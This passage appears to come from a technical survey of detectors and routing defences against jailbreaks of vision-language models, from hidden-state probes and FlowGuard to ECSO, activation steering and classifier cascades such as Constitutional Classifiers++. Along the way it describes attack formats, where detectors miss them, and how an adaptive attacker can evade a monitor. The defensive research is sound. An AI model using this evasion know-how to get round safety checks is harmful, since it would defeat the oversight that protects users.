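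Over four test sets, HiddenDetect had an average AUROC of 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL, compared with 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 for GradSafe. The attacks were not entirely new to HiddenDetect, because its six harmful prompts include a picture of an empty numbered list and pictures with a harmful phrase along the bottom, and these formats also appear in the test data. This overlap probably has little effect, since the prompts only determine a range of layers.

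Jiang and colleagues also examined where in the model the refusal signal appears. Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal across the layers. Jailbreaks produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and the peak came later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked late. The researchers suggest that the extra step of combining image and text delays the model's safety response. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the delay causes attacks to succeed.

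### Looking for unusual patterns of safety scores

Liang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In vision-language models, simple classifiers could separate safe from unsafe inputs with over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, compared with about the tenth in text-only models. Both findings could be true, because a hidden state can contain information about harm before it resembles any refusal word.

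The early separation might also be partly due to format. The safe training questions came from GQA and asked about pictures, such as whether a vehicle is tall. The unsafe ones came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A classifier could therefore do well by distinguishing questions about a picture from requests for instructions.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning to Detect more fully. These classifiers are the first part of the method. The researchers train one linear classifier per layer on 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs, none of them jailbreaks. They keep only the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on separate data. Each input then gets a short list of probabilities that it is unsafe, one from each remaining layer.

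Jailbreaks lower these probabilities but usually leave them above those of safe inputs. The ranges overlap too much for a separate threshold at each layer to work well, so the second part is an autoencoder. It learns the usual pattern across layers from 320 safe inputs. The risk score is the squared reconstruction error, ‖*Ŝ* − *S*‖², where *S* is the list of probabilities and *Ŝ* is the reconstruction.

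Suppose there are three layers. A safe input with probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.05) might have the reconstruction (0.06, 0.08, 0.05), for an error of 0.0005. A jailbreak with (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) might have the reconstruction (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for an error of 0.62.

This is still a novelty detector, but it ignores most of the ways an input can be unusual. A question about an unfamiliar subject should get a low score as long as the classifiers rate it as safe. Liang and colleagues tested this with university-level questions about art, computer science and mathematics. The average errors for these questions were similar to those for other harmless inputs and well below those for attacks.

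The team tested six attack methods that were absent from training. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.6, including the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% of harmless inputs to be flagged.

| Attack | Method | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Constructed and altered images | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| VAJM | Altered pixels | 0.996 | 79.7% |
| FC-Attack | Flowcharts | 0.990 | 47.7% |
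| UMK | Altered pixels and added text | 0.976 | 22.3% |
| JOOD | Inputs transformed into unusual forms | 0.967 | 44.3% |
| MML | Disguised text that the model must decode | 0.965 | 0% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack of one type, as happened with MML. In one example of MML, the harmful text is in a mirrored image, and the prompt asks the model to reconstruct it for a game. Liang and colleagues report that the errors for MML on LLaVA all fall between 0.44 and 0.54. Most harmless inputs from the MM-Vet2 benchmark have much lower errors, but a few have errors as high as 0.75. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs is therefore higher than the error of any MML attack, so the detector misses them all. It also missed every MML attack at this setting on the other two models. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless inputs, it caught almost all the MML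 attacks.

Hua and colleagues argue that a detector with an AUROC near 0.99 can lower its false-positive rate below 1% and still catch most attacks. That may be true for their detector, but the MML result shows that this claim needs testing for each attack.

One harmless input, a request for Python code to reproduce a figure, scored higher than an MML attack. Liang and colleagues attribute its score to the complexity of the task. The classifiers may instead have reacted to its form, since many of the unsafe training examples also ask the model to produce something, while the safe examples are questions about pictures. Replacing AdvBench with another set of harmful requests barely changed the results, but the safe questions stayed the same, so this test does not show which explanation is right.

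### Comparing the text, the image and both together

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowGuard, which looks for novelty in how a model combines an image with text. It runs the model three times and, rather than reading hidden states, records the probabilities for the first word of the answer: *P*ₜ from the text alone, *P*ᵥ from the image with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and *P* from the image and text together.

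FlowGuard calculates four numbers from these probabilities. They draw on a theory that divides the information from two sources into what they share, what only one provides, and what emerges from the combination:

- Redundancy is 1 − JSD(*P*ₜ, *P*ᵥ), where JSD is a measure of difference between 0 and 1. It is high when the text and the image lead to similar predictions.
- Visual uniqueness is KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₜ), which measures how far the combined prediction departs from the text-only one. Textual uniqueness is KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵥ), the same measure for the image-only prediction.
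- Synergy is (*H*(*P*ₜ) + *H*(*P*ᵥ))/2 − *H*(*P*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is positive when combining the sources makes the model more certain, and negative when it makes the model less certain.

The invented example below assumes that the first word of an answer is either "This" or "Sure". Each pair of percentages gives the probabilities of those two words in that order, and the four measures are in bits.

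| | Harmless input | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% |
| Image alone | 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% |
| Both together | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% |
| Redundancy | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Visual uniqueness | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Textual uniqueness | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Synergy | 0.39 | −0.53 |

In the attack, the text and the image each lead to the same prediction, so they are perfectly redundant. The problem is visible only when they are combined, which makes the model less certain.

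Yeon and colleagues calculated the four numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about images and trained an isolation forest on those numbers, with no attacks in the training data. An isolation forest splits the data at random many times and treats a point as unusual if few splits separate it from the rest.

On LLaVA-1.5, FlowGuard reduced UMK's success rate from 96.0% to 8.7% and FigStep's from 84.0% to 7.2%. It flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs, and accuracy on three sets of harmless questions fell by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points. When the researchers applied the same novelty detection to raw hidden states from the last layer, UMK still succeeded 52.8% of the time and accuracy on harmless questions fell by an average of 16.5 points. As with Learning to Detect, novelty detection worked much better when the researchers limited it to a few relevant measurements.

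FlowGuard is weaker against text-only attacks, where the image has little influence. One such attack fills the prompt with fake conversations in which an AI complies with harmful requests. FlowGuard reduced that attack's success rate from 58.4% to 14.2%, a drop of about three quarters, compared with about nine tenths for the UMK attack.

Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep the four numbers close to their average on harmless inputs. With a moderate effort to hide, the attack's success rate before blocking fell from 94.5% to 42.1%, and FlowGuard's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.78. With a stronger effort, the detector did little better than guessing, but the attack worked only 6.8% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the attacker targeted the harmless average rather than the detector's score, so a better attack may exist.

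### What each detector needs and what it misses

| Detector | What it needs | What was new in its test | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states, a list of words and 12 prompts | Most attack examples, but not all formats | MML on LLaVA (AUROC 0.33) |
| Learning to Detect | Hidden states and a few hundred safe and unsafe inputs, without jailbreaks | All six attack methods | MML at 1% false positives |
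| Contrastive scoring | Hidden states and 2,000 examples, including jailbreaks | All test datasets, harmless and malicious | Multi-turn attacks without examples; many false alarms |
| FlowGuard | Word probabilities, three runs of the model and harmless inputs | All attacks | Attacks only in the text |

A developer's choice of detector may depend on what each one requires. FlowGuard can work with a closed model if the service provides probabilities for the most likely next words. With this limited access to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept the average attack success rate to 10.4%. But it takes about 1.3 seconds per input, whereas contrastive scoring adds only 4% to 5.5% to the time of a single pass through LLaVA. Contrastive scoring also suits a developer who expects to collect a few examples of each new attack.

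The reported scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the harmless inputs in each test. Learning to Detect had an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images. When they came from MM-Vet2, which has more varied tasks, the average on the same five attacks was between 0.968 and 0.982.

Hua and colleagues found a larger effect using FLAVA, a separate model that has no access to the hidden states of the model under attack. A simple novelty detector using FLAVA's features had an AUROC of 0.977 on JailDAM's original test, but the best classifier using those features reached only 0.617 on the researchers' own, more varied test. JailDAM's test was evidently easy to pass by recognising which dataset an input came from, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will recognise a new attack.

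## What can be done with an input once it is scored as risky?

A risk score makes a system safer only if the system handles flagged inputs differently. The system can refuse them, pass them to a second classifier or a less capable model, or change how the same model processes them. These options differ in how much computation they need and in how much a harmless user loses when the detector flags their input by mistake.

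### Refusing outright

With a fixed refusal, the software stops after prefill and shows a prepared message, as Yang and colleagues did with their router-logit probe. This saves the time the model would have spent writing an answer, and it means an attack can succeed only if the detector misses it.

When a system refuses flagged inputs, a wrongly flagged user gets no answer, so the total loss depends on the false positive rate. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared refusing with answering again from text alone. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.0 with refusals and 30.6 with second attempts. The gap is small because the system flagged only 0.46% of these harmless questions. It would be larger for a detector with more false alarms, such as the one Yang and colleagues built for Kimi-VL.

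### Answering again without the image

The second attempt is part of a method called ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On". It relies on the fact that many vision-language models refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful images. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the request and image as usual.
2. The model sees its own answer, along with the request and image, and says whether the answer is harmful. If it says no, the user gets the answer.
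3. If it says yes, the model writes a caption of the image. The prompt includes the user's request, so that the caption covers the details that matter.
4. The model answers again using only the request and the caption, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Gou and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench, which puts the harmful part of a request in the image. One image contains the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the accompanying request asks for the steps to perform this activity. The caption turns those words into text, and the model then refuses the request. For generated pictures with a harmful phrase underneath, the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from about 49% to 86%.

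Removing the image seems to explain only part of ECSO's safety gain. On VLSafe, where the harm is in the text, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when the researchers left the image in during the last step, so the caption and the added instruction seem to account for most of the gain on that test. On MM-SafetyBench, leaving the image in reduced safety more.

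ECSO uses the model's judgement of its own answer as the trigger, instead of a probe, so a request that the model already refuses doesn't need a second attempt. LLaVA-1.5-7B was over 95% accurate when judging 1,000 of its own answers. However, users can't see any of an answer until the model has finished and judged it, and a flagged input needs two full answers, a judgement and a caption.

With a probe at the end of prefill, the system would not have to generate and judge an answer before routing the input, and users whose inputs were not flagged could read their answers as the model writes them. ECSO discards its first answer whenever it makes a second attempt, and *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) puts the average length of an ordinary answer at 148 tokens. But because a probe scores the input before the model has answered, the text-only route would also receive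 some requests that the model would have handled safely.

A harmless user on this route loses whatever the caption leaves out. In one example from Gou and colleagues, the answer depends on the positions of two elephants. A caption written for the question includes the positions, but a general caption omits them, and the model then answers incorrectly. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.78% of questions on the A-OKVQA benchmark correctly from images and 68.73% from captions, a loss of about one correct answer in eight.

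It is unclear how well ECSO works on newer models. In February 2026, *Risk Awareness Injection* compared several defences on Qwen3-VL-8B using the JailbreakV-28K benchmark. The average attack success rate was 18.16% with ECSO and 18.81% with no defence. Most of the successful attacks used jailbreak templates, which worked about half the time whether the image was a photograph, random noise or blank. The attack was probably in the text, so removing the image would not remove it. However, almost every ECSO figure in the paper's MM-SafetyBench table is 92% of the undefended one. Those figures do not look like separate measurements, so the JailbreakV-28K result needs some caution too.

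*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for ECSO on the same model. The attacks it tested fill the prompt with examples of an AI complying with harmful requests. ECSO reduced attack success from 57.65% to 31.31% when the attacker altered images, and from 53.08% to 29.88% when the attacker altered text. Whether the attack is in the image or the text therefore doesn't fully explain the poor result on JailbreakV-28K.

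### Adding instructions or examples to the prompt

A system can instead keep the image and add a safety instruction, but adding one to every input can make the model much less useful. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety prefix on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 320 attacks, made by presenting 40 requests about illegal activity in eight forms. The prefix cut attack success from 62.8% to 21.2%, but it also cut the model's MM-Vet score from 28.1 to 9.2. When the system added the prefix only to inputs that a classifier flagged, attack success stayed at 21.2% and the MM-Vet score was 27.8.

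The classifier is a small neural network that reads the final prompt token's hidden states from the last few layers. The extra text takes little compute to process, and a user whose input is wrongly flagged may still get a useful answer.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues add harmless demonstrations instead, which are examples of safe behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. They model the AI as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each example in the prompt shifting the odds between them:

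ln(*P*(harmful) / *P*(safe)) = ln(*λ* / (1 − *λ*)) + *αk* − *βm*

Here *λ* is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, *k* is the number of harmful examples and *m* the number of harmless ones. The weights *α* and *β* measure how much each kind of example shifts the odds. If *λ* is 2%, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.2, then eight harmful examples raise the probability of the harmful mode to 53%, and adding eight harmless ones lowers it to 18%.

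The two modes are a simplification, but attack success rises with the number of harmful examples. In the tests with altered images, it rose on Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.33% with no harmful examples to 64.98% with twelve.

Adding eight harmless demonstrations to every input reduced the same model's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to about 70.4. The researchers therefore use a separate detector with two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower threshold go through unchanged, those between the two get the demonstrations, and the system may refuse those above the upper one. With this routing, the average benchmark score was 71.5.

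With this system, 25.61% of the image attacks succeeded, compared with 38.10% when every input got the demonstrations. Giving demonstrations to fewer attacks should not make the model safer, so the refusals above the upper threshold probably explain much of the improvement. The result is good evidence for the combined system but provides little information about how well selective demonstrations work by themselves.

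### Changing the hidden states in proportion to risk

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it generates an answer. The system can scale the vector by the risk score, so that it steers the model strongly on risky inputs and only slightly on harmless ones. *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2025) describes an early version of this method for vision-language models, and Park and colleagues describe a fuller one.

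The risk score in this method does not come from a trained probe. The model first writes a one-sentence description of the image. It then receives a safety instruction, the description and the original input together, and generates three tokens. The system compares the word probabilities at these three positions, *y*₁ to *y*₃, with the typical ones for refusals, *p*₁ to *p*₃. It uses cosine similarity and gives the most weight to the first token:

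*S* = cos(*y*₁ + 0.3*y*₂ + 0.09*y*₃, *p*₁ + 0.3*p*₂ + 0.09*p*₃)

A logistic function converts this similarity into a risk score between 0 and 1:

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*S* − *S*₀)))

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *a* is 15.96 and *S*₀ is 0.712. A similarity of 0.40 gives a risk score of 0.007, while 0.75 gives 0.65 and 0.95 gives 0.98.

The system then returns to the original input, without the safety instruction, and adjusts the last layer's hidden state *h* for the first three tokens of the answer:

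*h*′ = *h* + *r*(*μ* − *h*)

The vector *μ* is the average hidden state at that position when the model responds to 50 harmful text requests. The formula gives a weighted average of *h* and *μ*. If *r* is close to 0, the answer barely changes. If *r* is close to 1, the hidden state is almost the same as in a typical refusal, and the model begins its answer with words such as "I'm sorry". A user whose harmless input gets a high risk score is therefore about as badly off as with a fixed refusal.

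The table compares the adaptive method with a system that adds the safety instruction and image description to every input. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the first three numeric columns are attack success rates.

| Treatment | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 59.3% | 40.1% | 30.5 |
| Instruction and description on every input | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 28.6 |
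| Steering scaled by risk | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 30.5 |

The always-on instruction provides nearly all the safety, and adaptive steering restores the lost usefulness, though not always completely. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the MM-Vet score fell from 52.8 to 50.8. On XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 7.2% of harmless requests with steering, compared with 4.0% with no defense and 46.0% with another safety prompt applied to every input.

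Preparing the method took less than two minutes, but each input, harmless or not, requires an image description, another prefill and three extra tokens. The method is also vulnerable to attacks on the opening words of an answer, which it uses both to measure risk and to steer. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 2.6% to 28.9% when the researchers added an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is". Without the defense, the same modified prompts had a success rate of 44.2%.

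SafeSteer does use a classifier on hidden states. It converts the classifier's probability of harm *p* into a steering strength, and then adjusts the hidden state at one layer for the first tokens of the answer:

*α* = *α*₀(2*p* − 1)

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖*v* / ‖*v*‖

The vector *v* starts as the difference between the hidden states with and without the safety prefix. SafeSteer strengthens the part of *v* that lies along a few directions common to many inputs and weakens the rest, which is more likely to be noise. With *α*₀ set to 1, SafeSteer adds a vector 80% as long as the hidden state when the probability is 0.9, and adds nothing when it is 0.5.

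On LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the unfiltered vector to the selective safety prefix lowered attack success from 21.2% to 13.4%. Filtering the vector lowered it further to 10.9%, and scaling the vector's strength by risk lowered it to 5.9%. The full system scored 29.8 on MM-Vet, slightly higher than the undefended model's 28.1. Harmless questions took 2.05 seconds on average, up from 1.71. Malicious ones took 2.42 seconds, down from 4.26, probably because refusals are short.

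If *p* is below 0.5, the formula makes *α* negative, and the system steers the model away from the safety direction to make its answer more informative. If the classifier gives an attack a probability of 0.1, the model may therefore be less safe than it would be with no defence. The average success rates do not show how often this happens.

A single steering vector may also be too simple for a request that involves several kinds of harm. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes a method for text models that estimates a risk for each category of harm and combines the corresponding safety directions. It then rotates the hidden state towards the combined direction by an angle that depends on the estimated risks.

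### What a wrongly flagged user still gets

Applying a treatment to every harmless input shows what a wrongly flagged user would receive. The results below come from the experiments above. Because the models and benchmarks differ, it is more useful to compare the two scores within each row than scores across rows.

| Treatment of harmless inputs | Model and benchmark | Normal score | Score with treatment |
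|---|---|---|---|
| Caption instead of image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, A-OKVQA | 78.78% | 68.73% |
| Safety prefix from SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-Vet | 28.1 | 9.2 |
| Safety instruction and image description | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-Vet | 30.5 | 28.6 |
| Eight harmless demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B, average of several | 72.1 | 70.4 |

A fixed refusal would score zero in every row. The two safety instructions affect the same model very differently, so a developer should measure the loss for the exact wording of the instruction they use.

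A milder route than refusal also allows a lower threshold. If a text-only rerun with captions loses one correct answer in eight, the detector can raise about eight times as many false alarms as it could with a fixed refusal, for the same total loss of correct answers. The detector can then catch more attacks, but this helps only if the milder route stops them.

### Routing by expected correctness

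The same mechanism can also route difficult questions to a more capable model. In *ReLope*, a small vision-language model processes the question, and a probe on its hidden states scores how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the score is below a threshold, the system sends the question to GPT-4.1, a larger and more expensive model.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues found that it is harder to predict whether a model will answer correctly when it is given images than when it is given captions. On A-OKVQA, a probe at the final prompt token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.819 with images and 0.853 with captions, although the model answered more questions correctly with images. Adding an unrelated image to each caption lowered the AUROC only to 0.847, so the presence of image tokens explains little of the gap. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because changing the input also changes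 which questions the model answers correctly.

Part of the problem is how the probe reads the hidden states, since an attention probe reduced the gap from 3.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The full ReLope method trains a copy of one layer for the routing decision without changing the model's answers. It raised the AUROC with images to 0.862 and added less than 2% to the standard probe's processing time. These results are about correctness, so they do not show that risk is also harder to read from images.

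Better prediction did not translate directly into more correct answers from the whole system. The larger model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the system's accuracy depends on both which questions are sent to that model and how it answers them.

### Separating the detector from the route

The attack success rate of a safety system has the same problem, because it combines the detector's ability to select attacks with the route's ability to stop them:

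*A* = *R* × *a*(flagged) + (1 − *R*) × *a*(missed)

*A* is the overall attack success rate and *R* is the detector's recall. The other two terms are the success rate of flagged attacks after the alternative processing and the success rate of missed attacks under normal processing.

Suppose a system receives 100 attacks whose harmful instructions are entirely in the text, and half of any group of them would succeed without a defence. Removing the image leaves those instructions in place, so rerunning the model without it stops none of the attacks.

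| Attacks flagged | Route | Flagged attacks that succeed | Missed attacks that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Text-only rerun | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 90 | Fixed refusal | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | Fixed refusal | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The first system is no safer than having no defence, even though its detector catches 90% of attacks. The last system has a much worse detector but lets through half as many successful attacks.

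The SafeSteer experiment separates the classifier's effect from the route's by testing the safety prefix on all inputs and then only on flagged ones. In both cases, 68 of the 320 attacks succeeded, so a better classifier would not have reduced that number, and further progress had to come from a better route. The classifier also flagged few harmless inputs. The prefix lowered the MM-Vet score by 18.9 points when applied to every question but by only 0.3 points when applied selectively, which suggests that the classifier flagged roughly 1.6% of the questions. However, all the harmless inputs in this test came from MM-Vet, and the classifier might do worse on more varied ones.

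The published averages do not show why ECSO did poorly on Qwen3-VL-8B. The model may have failed to recognise its harmful answers, or it may have recognised them and then written harmful answers again from the captions. Knowing how many attacks reached the second attempt, and how many of those succeeded, would settle this.

The results on harmless questions do suggest that the trigger was imprecise. *Risk Awareness Injection* reports that ECSO reduced the model's MM-Vet score from 60.1 to 55.3, a loss of 8%. A second attempt cannot score below zero, so the answers that ECSO replaced must have earned at least 8% of the original score. In the tests by Gou and colleagues, none of the five older models wrongly flagged more than 4.6% of MM-Vet questions.

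## What does a second check add to the first?

Before a system refuses a flagged input, it can check the flag with a second detector that is slower and uses more compute. This arrangement is called a cascade. The second detector sees only part of the traffic and is usually there to remove false alarms, which easily outnumber correct detections when harmful inputs are rare.

### Why most flags are false alarms

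Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. A system that refused every flagged request would therefore turn away about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped.

The system could add a second check with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and refuse only the requests that both detectors flag. If the two detectors' errors are independent, it would refuse 810 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about 62% of refusals would be correct. The second check would process only 1.1% of the traffic, but the system would miss 90 more attacks than with the first check alone.

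Independence is a strong assumption, because the same feature of a request can mislead both detectors. Both might flag a novelist's question about poisons, for example. If the second check wrongly flags half of the harmless requests that the probe flagged, 4,995 false alarms remain instead of 500, and only 14% of refusals are correct. In the worst case, it flags all 9,990 and removes no false alarms.

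The second check could have an overall false positive rate of 5% in each of these cases, since 5% of all harmless requests is 49,950. Testing the two detectors separately does not show how well they will work together, so a developer has to measure the second check's false positive rate on the harmless inputs that the first one flags.

When both detectors must flag a request, the pair catches more harmful requests if their misses overlap. If each detector misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, the pair catches 900 when they miss the same 100, but only 800 when they have no misses in common.

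### Three ways to combine two checks

The example above uses the *confirm* rule, under which the second check sees only flagged inputs and both detectors must flag an input. Under the *screen* rule, the second check sees only the inputs that the first did not flag, and a flag from either detector is enough. The third rule is to *defer* only the uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues define it with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score *s*:

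- If *s* ≤ τ₁, the system treats the input as harmless.
- If τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, the second check decides.
- If *s* ≥ τ₂, the system treats the input as risky.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the same million requests if the checks' errors are independent. The deferral results are for a hypothetical case in which 600 harmful and 100 harmless requests score above τ₂, and 360 harmful and 30,000 harmless ones fall in the middle band.

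| Rule | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Second checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 900 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Second check alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1,000,000 |
| Confirm | 810 | 500 | 10,890 |
| Screen | 990 | 59,440 | 989,110 |
| Defer | 924 | 1,600 | 30,360 |

Screening catches the most harm, but it flags six times as many harmless requests as the probe alone and takes almost as much computation as checking everything. Deferral misses fewer harmful requests and flags fewer harmless ones than the probe alone. Much of its advantage comes from the low value of τ₁, which sends the second check 60 harmful requests that the probe alone would have let through. Confirmation with the same low threshold would catch 864 harmful requests and flag 1,505 harmless ones.

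Confirmation and screening are extreme cases of deferral. If τ₂ is so high that no input reaches it, every input above τ₁ needs confirmation. If τ₁ is so low that every input exceeds it, the second check screens everything below τ₂. A developer who searches over both thresholds will therefore never do worse with deferral than with confirmation or screening on the data used for the search, but may do worse on new data.

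The average compute per request is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the first and second checks and *e* is the share of requests that reach the second. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues warn that the compute and the detection rate must be calculated for the same rule. An earlier version of their code paired the low compute of confirmation with the detection rate of screening, a combination that no single cascade could achieve.

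### Deferring uncertain cases in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested deferral on text prompts that might be requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage was their rolling-window probe, and the second was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same text. Their error measure, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either. A cascade with about one fiftieth of Flash's cost also had a lower error than Flash alone.

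The two detectors have different weaknesses, which probably explains the gain. The probe missed 2.41% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. The probe also raised false alarms on 6.71% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.09% for Flash. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%.

Deferring more cases to the second model eventually increased the error, so the probe was more accurate than the second model on some inputs with very high or low scores. The cascade that used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as its second model did worse than the one with Flash at every level of cost, even though the researchers excluded Pro's reasoning from the cost.

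The method for choosing thresholds starts by deferring every input to the language model, then lets the probe decide more and more of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring inputs. At each step, it expands the probe's range at whichever end adds less error per call saved. This works better than deferring a band of equal width on both sides of a single threshold, because the probe may be more reliable at one end than at the other. The method can also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget of calls. This switching is risky in a safety system, because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until the more lenient pair was applied.

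The cost saving is much better established than the error reduction. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on test data. They also give two figures for the share of cases deferred at the best setting, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix.

Attacks may be especially common among the uncertain cases. *D^2-Monitor* (2026) describes a cascade of two probes for text diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage over several steps. The cascade counts the steps at which the first probe's score is close to the decision boundary, and passes inputs with a high count to the second probe. Most of the inputs it passed on were adversarial. This favours deferral, but under both deferral and confirmation, an attacker who can push the first score well below the boundary avoids the second check.

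### A production cascade at Anthropic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all layers. It scores the request and then the answer as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

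*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

This differs from strict confirmation because a strong score from one stage can outweigh a weak opposing score from the other. Suppose the system refuses when *z* is above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, *z* is 0.85 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the probe gives only 2, *z* is −0.25 and the exchange continues.

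Escalation is milder than refusal, so the first check can use a loose threshold. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges therefore ended in a refusal.

A probe is useful as the first stage because it uses almost no compute. The previous version used a small language model as the first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that version used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The new system, with a probe, uses about 0.055 units, or about an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

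The comparison covers four systems. The oldest checks inputs and outputs separately, and the second uses one large classifier that reads each answer together with its request. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Refusals of real traffic |
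|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single large classifier, with no visible loss of protection. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four systems, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to show that it is more robust than the version before it. At the earlier version's rate, they would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one.

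The absence of a universal jailbreak should also be interpreted with some caution. Bounty programme testers found none for the version with two language-model classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier share fewer errors, perhaps because a probe uses the protected model's internal states while an external classifier uses the text. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two language-model classifiers, although the probe uses much less compute. The researchers tuned the weights of each average on the test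 data, but equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier worked almost as well.

### A test with images

Neither of these studies reports results for images. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested confirmation and screening on two vision-language models, and both rules did worse than a single detector. They used VSCBench and MSSBench, two benchmarks in which whether a request is dangerous depends on the image, and kept every test image out of the training data.

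The first check was a linear probe on the average hidden state of the image tokens. The second check ran the same model again with safety instructions around the request and applied another linear probe to the result. The researchers chose thresholds on separate data so that each complete system would flag at most 5% of harmless inputs. For the smaller model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, the table gives the share of hazards caught, then the share of harmless inputs flagged.

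| Benchmark | Probe alone | Confirm | Screen | Second check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 34.9% / 2.4% | 4.2% / 0.0% | 20.6% / 3.6% | 10.1% / 5.4% |
| MSSBench | 40.3% / 6.7% | 16.9% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 3.3% |

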